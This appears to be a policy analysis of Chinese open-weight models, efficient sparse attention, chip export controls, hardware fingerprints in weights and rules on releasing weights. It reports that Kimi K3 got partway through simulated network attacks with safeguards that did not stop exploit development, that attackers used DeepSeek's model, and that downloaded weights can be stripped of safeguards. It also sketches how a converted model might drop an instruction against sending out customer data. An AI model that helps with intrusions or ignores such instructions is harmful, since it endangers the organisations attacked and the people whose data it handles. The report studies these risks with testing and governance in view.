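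Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought advanced chips and sold time on them to customers in China. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against this practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such arrangements, but Morrison Foerster considers this claim contestable.

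TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Twelve million TPP is therefore 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35% of peak speed, a data centre at this limit would need about 428 days for V4-Pro's estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 190 days for V4.1-Flash. A lab could hardly plan around 428 days, but six months is bearable, so a more efficient model can make a fixed hardware limit much less restrictive.

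However, one training run is only a small part of what a lab uses chips for. According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing also restricts imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. V4-Pro's final training run would have occupied about 1% of them. Chip limits probably restrict how many experiments a lab can run and how many users it can serve more than they restrict final training runs. Sparse attention also saves the most compute in serving.

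### Huawei chips and Nvidia fingerprints

DeepSeek-V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek almost certainly trained it on Nvidia's. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei confirmed on 24 April 2026, around the time of the release, that its Ascend clusters would support the model. DeepSeek's own report makes the narrower claim that the team tested one kernel on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The kernel overlaps the experts' computation with the traffic between chips. In general use, it was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, but DeepSeek published only the version for Nvidia chips.

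Such a kernel is useful on hardware with slow connections. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's experts perform 6,144 operations for every byte sent between chips. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes per second to complete the whole transfer while it computes, and a faster connection adds little.

Training on Huawei chips seems to have gone badly. Citing unnamed insiders, the Chinese outlet 36Kr attributes V4's delay partly to the work of moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, and describes a serious training failure in mid-2025. ChinaTalk, which translated the report, concludes that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips after all.

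Published weights later provided technical evidence. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* looked for traces of the random numbers a model starts with. Common training software divides generating these numbers among a chip's cores, so their pattern depends on how many cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but does not erase the pattern. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the core counts as 132 for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 148 or 152 for Blackwell.

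V4-Flash matched the 148-core Blackwell chips and V4-Pro the 152-core ones. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, and its matches were far too strong to be chance. A match shows which chip generated a model's starting weights and makes training on the same kind of chip likely, but it does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Using the same rule of six operations per parameter, Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips over two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The best estimate is well above the new limit for rented capacity.

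Not every lab needs Nvidia chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on clusters of other specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no sign of Nvidia chips in the model's weights.

### Does scarcity drive the work on efficiency?

A common explanation for China's efficient models is that export controls forced the labs to build them. If so, the controls partly defeat themselves by encouraging methods that make chips matter less. Some evidence supports this explanation. 36Kr's sources say that DeepSeek postponed work on generating images and other media mainly because it lacked compute and cash. A Chinese technology blogger translated by ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek designed V4 to run on domestic chips because compute is scarce and agents need more and more of it.

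But the labs had good reason to want these savings anyway. DeepSeek's stated motive for V4 is long reasoning and agent work, for which full attention is expensive on any chip. Developers without a chip shortage have done similar work. Google and OpenAI use sliding windows, NVIDIA designed LatentMoE to get more out of each operation, and Mistral adopted DSA although American controls on China do not apply to it. (Sber, the Russian adopter, does face such controls.)

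MiniMax's history does not fit the scarcity explanation well. Unemployment Labs finds that MiniMax's M2 series, which used full attention, was still on Hopper chips in April 2026. M3, which introduced sparse attention two months later, has a Blackwell fingerprint. Moonshot also added DSA to K3.1 Pro after moving to Blackwell. Access to better chips did not stop either company from adopting methods that save compute, though neither fingerprint shows how many chips the company had. Scarcity probably makes each saving more valuable and some labs more willing to put up with complicated software, but the evidence does not show that the methods depended on scarcity.

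### More chips still help

Chinese labs still need chips despite using more efficient methods. The blogger in ChinaTalk's article says that a shortage of compute for serving users held back GLM-5.1, which already used DSA in every layer. Tencent had also released a DSA model by the time BIS issued its rule on rented chips, but its president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Companies often exaggerate how much a regulation will hurt them, but Tencent would have little reason to object if DSA had made more chips unnecessary.

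When two labs use the same method, the one with ten times as many chips can still process ten times as many tokens. Chip controls can preserve this lead as long as they maintain the gap in chip numbers, even while the smaller lab's models improve. They are much less able to prevent a lab from reaching a particular capability, because the number of chips required keeps falling.

China's chip supply may shrink further. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. If the halt lasts and BIS enforces its rule on rented chips, the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test of how far efficiency can replace hardware.

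## What shared techniques mean for control over open-weight releases

Compute thresholds and chip limits mostly take effect before a developer finishes a model. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people have copies on their own computers. Labs that quickly copy each other's methods may produce more such releases. However, a published method and a published model are not equally hard to control.

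### Methods and weights

A lab that reads DeepSeek's report on DSA still needs training data, chips, kernels and serving software, and the typical outside adopter took about 13 months to release anything. Anyone with enough hardware can run published weights on the day of release without repeating this work, and the download includes whatever the model has learned about chemistry or computer security. Other companies can also build on the weights. Naive-N0.5-Flash, for example, is built on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5.

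Nobody can take back a published method or a released set of weights, but the weights are harder to control. If testers discover two months after a release that the model helps with some kind of attack, the developer can change the copy on its own servers within hours but can't change the downloaded copies. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, developers of open-weight models are less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than those who only host a model. Each lab that adopts a method, however, still has to train a model and decide whether to release it, which gives the lab and its government another chance to act.

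### Does copying weaken oversight?

One argument is that shared techniques weaken control over open-weight releases. If published methods let many labs build similar models, a lab that holds back a dangerous model gains little time, because a rival soon releases something close to it. Efficient attention also lowers the cost of running a model as an agent for hours or days, so more people can run such agents. Users can also remove safeguards from weights they have downloaded. Regulating one company would then give a regulator little control over which models are released or how people use them.

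Training a very large model still takes more than knowing the methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts only four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters as of 20 October, and cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even DeepSeek, which invented DSA, has had trouble keeping up. According to Chinese press reports collected in ChinaTalk's earlier article, *DeepSeek-V4*, the company sought outside money in April 2026 to train larger models and keep its staff, after losing core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

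Still, by Raschka's list, ten developers released large open models with learned selection between September and late November 2026. A government can keep track of ten or twenty companies, so the small number of developers is a good argument against the view that oversight is impossible. But it does little to answer the point about restraint, because ten rivals are enough to weaken a company's reason for holding a model back.

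Hardware also limits who can run the largest models, though less than their size suggests. ITHome puts the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes with four. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so even the smaller version fills ten of them, and the server needs more memory for the text it processes. That is too much for a home computer, but companies rent out chips by the hour. If an H200 costs $4 an hour, twice what DeepSeek assumed for its older H800 chips, sixteen of them cost $64 an hour. A small company or an organised criminal group could afford that.

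Smaller models need much less. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 276 gigabytes, so three H200s could hold the model with plenty of room for its cache.

People without such hardware can pay a company to host the model, and that company can watch for misuse and cut off customers. According to the newspaper Metro Libre, Moonshot's licence requires a company that offers K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This condition is presumably about money rather than safety, but a developer or a government could attach safety conditions in the same way. Such conditions would not affect a group that secretly runs its own copy.

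Cheaper serving makes agents available to more people. Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3, so the same budget buys 50% more tokens. DeepSeek has also released DeepInfer, the software it uses internally to serve its models. Brand and Lambert expect other hosts to adopt it quickly and either cut their prices or keep the savings as profit.

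The harm from lower prices is harder to estimate. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This finding shows that attackers use open-weight models, but it does not separate the effect of low cost from that of running a model without supervision. Lower prices also help defenders, who have far more software to check than any attacker has to break.

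Open release also lets outsiders test a model outside its developer's service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 both on Moonshot's own service, with its filter active, and as published weights on another company's servers, without that filter. The two setups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the filter may not explain every difference between them. An auditor of a closed model can test only the version its developer offers. Shared designs may also help auditors, because a tool for examining DSA's indexer in one model should work on others that use it with few changes, but a weakness in the indexer could affect all of them.

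But testing a model does not give anyone the power to stop its release. Moonshot released K3's weights despite the results of tests by the British and American governments. According to Forkast, K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

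### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that material on hacking and finding vulnerabilities had ended up in the data for mid-training, the stage between general training and post-training, and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming data.

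To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot compared the finished model with a similar version trained without it on an internal test, xdev-bench-hard. In this test, a model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. ITHome's copy of the results also includes two rival open-weight models.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
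| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |

The removal doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four out of five problems. It also did better than K3, according to The Indian Express. This may be partly because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, and leaving out new material would not remove abilities K3 already had. General programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, probably also helps a model find vulnerabilities.

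Repeated attempts could reduce the effect further. If the released model had an 81% chance of success on each try, and tries were independent, at least one of two tries would succeed 96% of the time, more often than a single try by the unfiltered version. Real attempts are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

DeepSeek's score is the most direct evidence here about whether one developer's restraint matters. K3.1 Pro would have been the best open model in this comparison by 4.8 points without the removal, but after it the model scored below one that DeepSeek had already released under the MIT licence. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and on this test they did not extend the frontier for open models either. But someone who wanted the most capable open model for this purpose could download DeepSeek's.

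These scores come from one test, which Moonshot designed and ran itself, and The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified the results. The comparison does support the modest conclusion that a developer can noticeably reduce one dangerous ability and still release a strong general model, though the ability that remains is considerable.

Other companies besides Moonshot also held something back. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced Hy4's hacking abilities before releasing it and that Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Before releasing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Rivals are less likely to undo one company's restraint if they hold back as well.

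Ding and Anderson connect this shift to the export ban that China's government proposed on 16 October. The published proposal came too late to have caused Moonshot's shift, because the company announced K3.1 Pro eight days later and must have chosen its training data much earlier. But the Ministry of Commerce says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so Moonshot may have known about the proposal in advance.

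### What the rules cover

Governments can try to control a method, a model's weights or the company that made the model. The table compares EU, Chinese and US rules by which of these they cover.

| Measure | Status | Methods | Weights | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | No | Yes, through duties on the provider | Providers that put models on the EU market |
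| China's export proposal | Draft; registration in force since 16 October 2026 | Yes, unless already public | Yes, with automatic licences for open-source releases | Exporters of listed technologies |
| US order on DeepSeek | In force since July 2026 | Unclear | Yes, in civilian federal systems | DeepSeek and its affiliates |

The AI Act regulates models, so sharing a method does not trigger any duties under it. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of the strongest models therefore cannot avoid the Act's requirements by releasing them openly. The timing of the duties matters more for these open models than for hosted ones, because a provider that discovers a risk after release can report it but cannot withdraw the downloaded copies.

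China's draft comes closest to controlling methods. ChinaTalk explains that exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the second condition. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is far below the size and compute thresholds but might qualify through a ranking. Because the rankings include training efficiency, a more efficient training method could bring a model under the rule.

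"Core technology" includes model weights, source code, architecture design and techniques for faster training or serving. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) advises companies to check whether they are sending any of these abroad, even without a complete model. A lab could therefore need a licence to share an unpublished successor to DSA with a foreign partner.

The ministry told reporters that the controls would exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). DSA, KDA and mHC all fit that description, so the controls would not cover them. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would let companies export almost as soon as they report the export. Selling access to a model through an API would not count as an export of technology,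 but installing a covered model abroad would.

For open releases, the draft therefore looks more like a duty to notify the government than a system of case-by-case approval. This is why Brand and Lambert think the alarm about it is overblown, though they report that others think Beijing could use the framework more strictly later. They also say the draft may have a narrower aim of preventing deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. The draft is stricter on hacking, as it would ban the export of certain AI tools for generating malicious code and require a licence for some that find vulnerabilities.

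Only the registration requirement is in force so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, citing an account run by China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. That suggests registration caused little delay. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said it was still unsettled which technologies would be controlled and which activities would have to be registered.

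ChinaTalk expects some companies to release large models early, before the rule becomes final, since the rule would not cover technology that is already public. Labs could also stay under the threshold by keeping models just below two trillion parameters, though this would limit labs more as models grow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters.

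The American order targets one supplier, DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security issued it in July 2026 and published it on 20 October. It requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Private businesses and individuals may still use them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) reports that many government contractors must also look for DeepSeek products in their work and report any within three business days of finding them.

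Most of DHS's stated reasons relate to DeepSeek's own service. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department worries that DeepSeek collects users' personal data and that their prompts could reach the Chinese government through the company's servers. Neither concern applies to weights that an agency runs on its own isolated computer. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which could affect a downloaded copy. It cites research on DeepSeek's iPhone app as evidence, but that research reveals little about the weights.

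The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the scope of that phrase is unclear. Brand and Lambert ask whether it includes fine-tuned versions or models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and name NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which has relied heavily on DeepSeek models in training. Attention methods raise a similar question. Mistral Large 4 uses DSA, but Mistral built the method into its own model, which hardly makes it a DeepSeek implementation in the ordinary sense. The phrase might, however, cover model-serving software that contains DeepSeek's published kernels.

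DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the DHS order names, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. The order therefore does not stop agencies from using GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with the same kind of attention as DeepSeek's. This makes sense if the aim is to keep one company out of government systems, but the order would barely limit what open-weight models can do, because labs that share methods can build substitutes.

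### Safety tests after a change of attention

When a developer replaces a model's attention method, earlier safety results may no longer apply. The retraining changes the parameters, which could make the model more or less likely to refuse a request. The new method may also cause the model to miss an instruction it used to follow. DeepSeek's comparison of V3.2-Exp with V3.1-Terminus measured knowledge, reasoning, programming and tool use, so it provides no direct evidence on either risk.

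Suppose an agent's first instruction is never to send customer data outside the company, and after 119,000 tokens of work it is about to upload a file. A DSA layer can attend to the instruction only if it is among the 2,048 tokens the indexer selects, or about 1.7% of the text. The indexer should usually find an instruction that the original model weighted heavily, but one that matters only once in a hundred steps is harder to find.

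Short safety tests cannot detect this problem, because the indexer selects every token of a short exchange. They show only whether retraining changed the model's behaviour.

A useful test would put the same instruction at different positions in texts of several lengths and compare the model before and after the conversion. If violations are rare, the test would need many runs. For example, if the original model breaks the instruction in 2% of runs and the converted model in 4%, testers would need about 1,140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each run were a single call with 119,000 tokens of prepared history, the input would cost about $270 per version at K3.1 Pro's list price. Cheaper long inputs therefore make this testing more affordable, though they also help attackers.

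With open weights, testers can also record which tokens each indexer selects. When a model fails to follow an instruction, they could then check whether the indexers had selected any of the instruction's tokens. Outsiders cannot make this check on a closed model.

Someone would have to repeat the safety tests after every conversion, including conversions by other companies. For example, Xiaomi's safety tests of MiMo-V2.5 would not show how Naive-N0.5-Flash behaves with DSA in nine of its layers. The EU's rules would probably not make a company that converts another company's model responsible for new tests, because a conversion uses too little compute.

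### Slowing the frontier while methods spread

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier. Fast copying complicates any such proposal, because labs behind the frontier can use the slowdown to catch up.

If followers are six months behind and keep their usual pace, a three-month pause by the leaders halves the gap, and a nine-month pause puts the followers three months ahead. Shared methods shorten these times by speeding up followers. A follower that works 25% faster would cover six months of progress in 4.8 months. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which suggests that a pause by the leading American labs alone could last only a few months before open models caught up in that field.

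This calculation assumes that followers can keep their pace without the leaders, which depends on what they copy. Chinese labs publish attention methods such as DSA and KDA themselves and would continue to do so during an American pause. But training on the outputs of stronger models brings diminishing returns when those models stop improving. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of training this way on an industrial scale. If the agencies are right about the scale, a pause by the leaders would also slow their followers. It would have less effect on followers that rely more on shared methods and their own research.

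An agreement that included the main Chinese developers would largely remove the risk of being overtaken. Such an agreement is conceivable because there are so few companies, and several of them have already limited their models' hacking abilities. But that limit was narrow, and Moonshot still released a model that it describes as close to the best closed ones in many other areas. A company would give up much more by agreeing to delay such a model altogether.

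Researchers would also keep finding more efficient methods during a pause in large training runs. If these methods halved the compute needed for a given result over a one-year pause, a lab that resumed with the same chips could train as though it had twice as many. A pause would therefore delay new capabilities, but they might arrive in a larger jump afterwards.

Governments could ask labs to stop publishing such methods. That would slow the spread of the methods, but other labs could still invent them independently. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to examine how the models work. It is better to intervene when a lab is deciding whether to release a particular model's weights, because testers can measure what that model can do and the lab can still change or withhold it.
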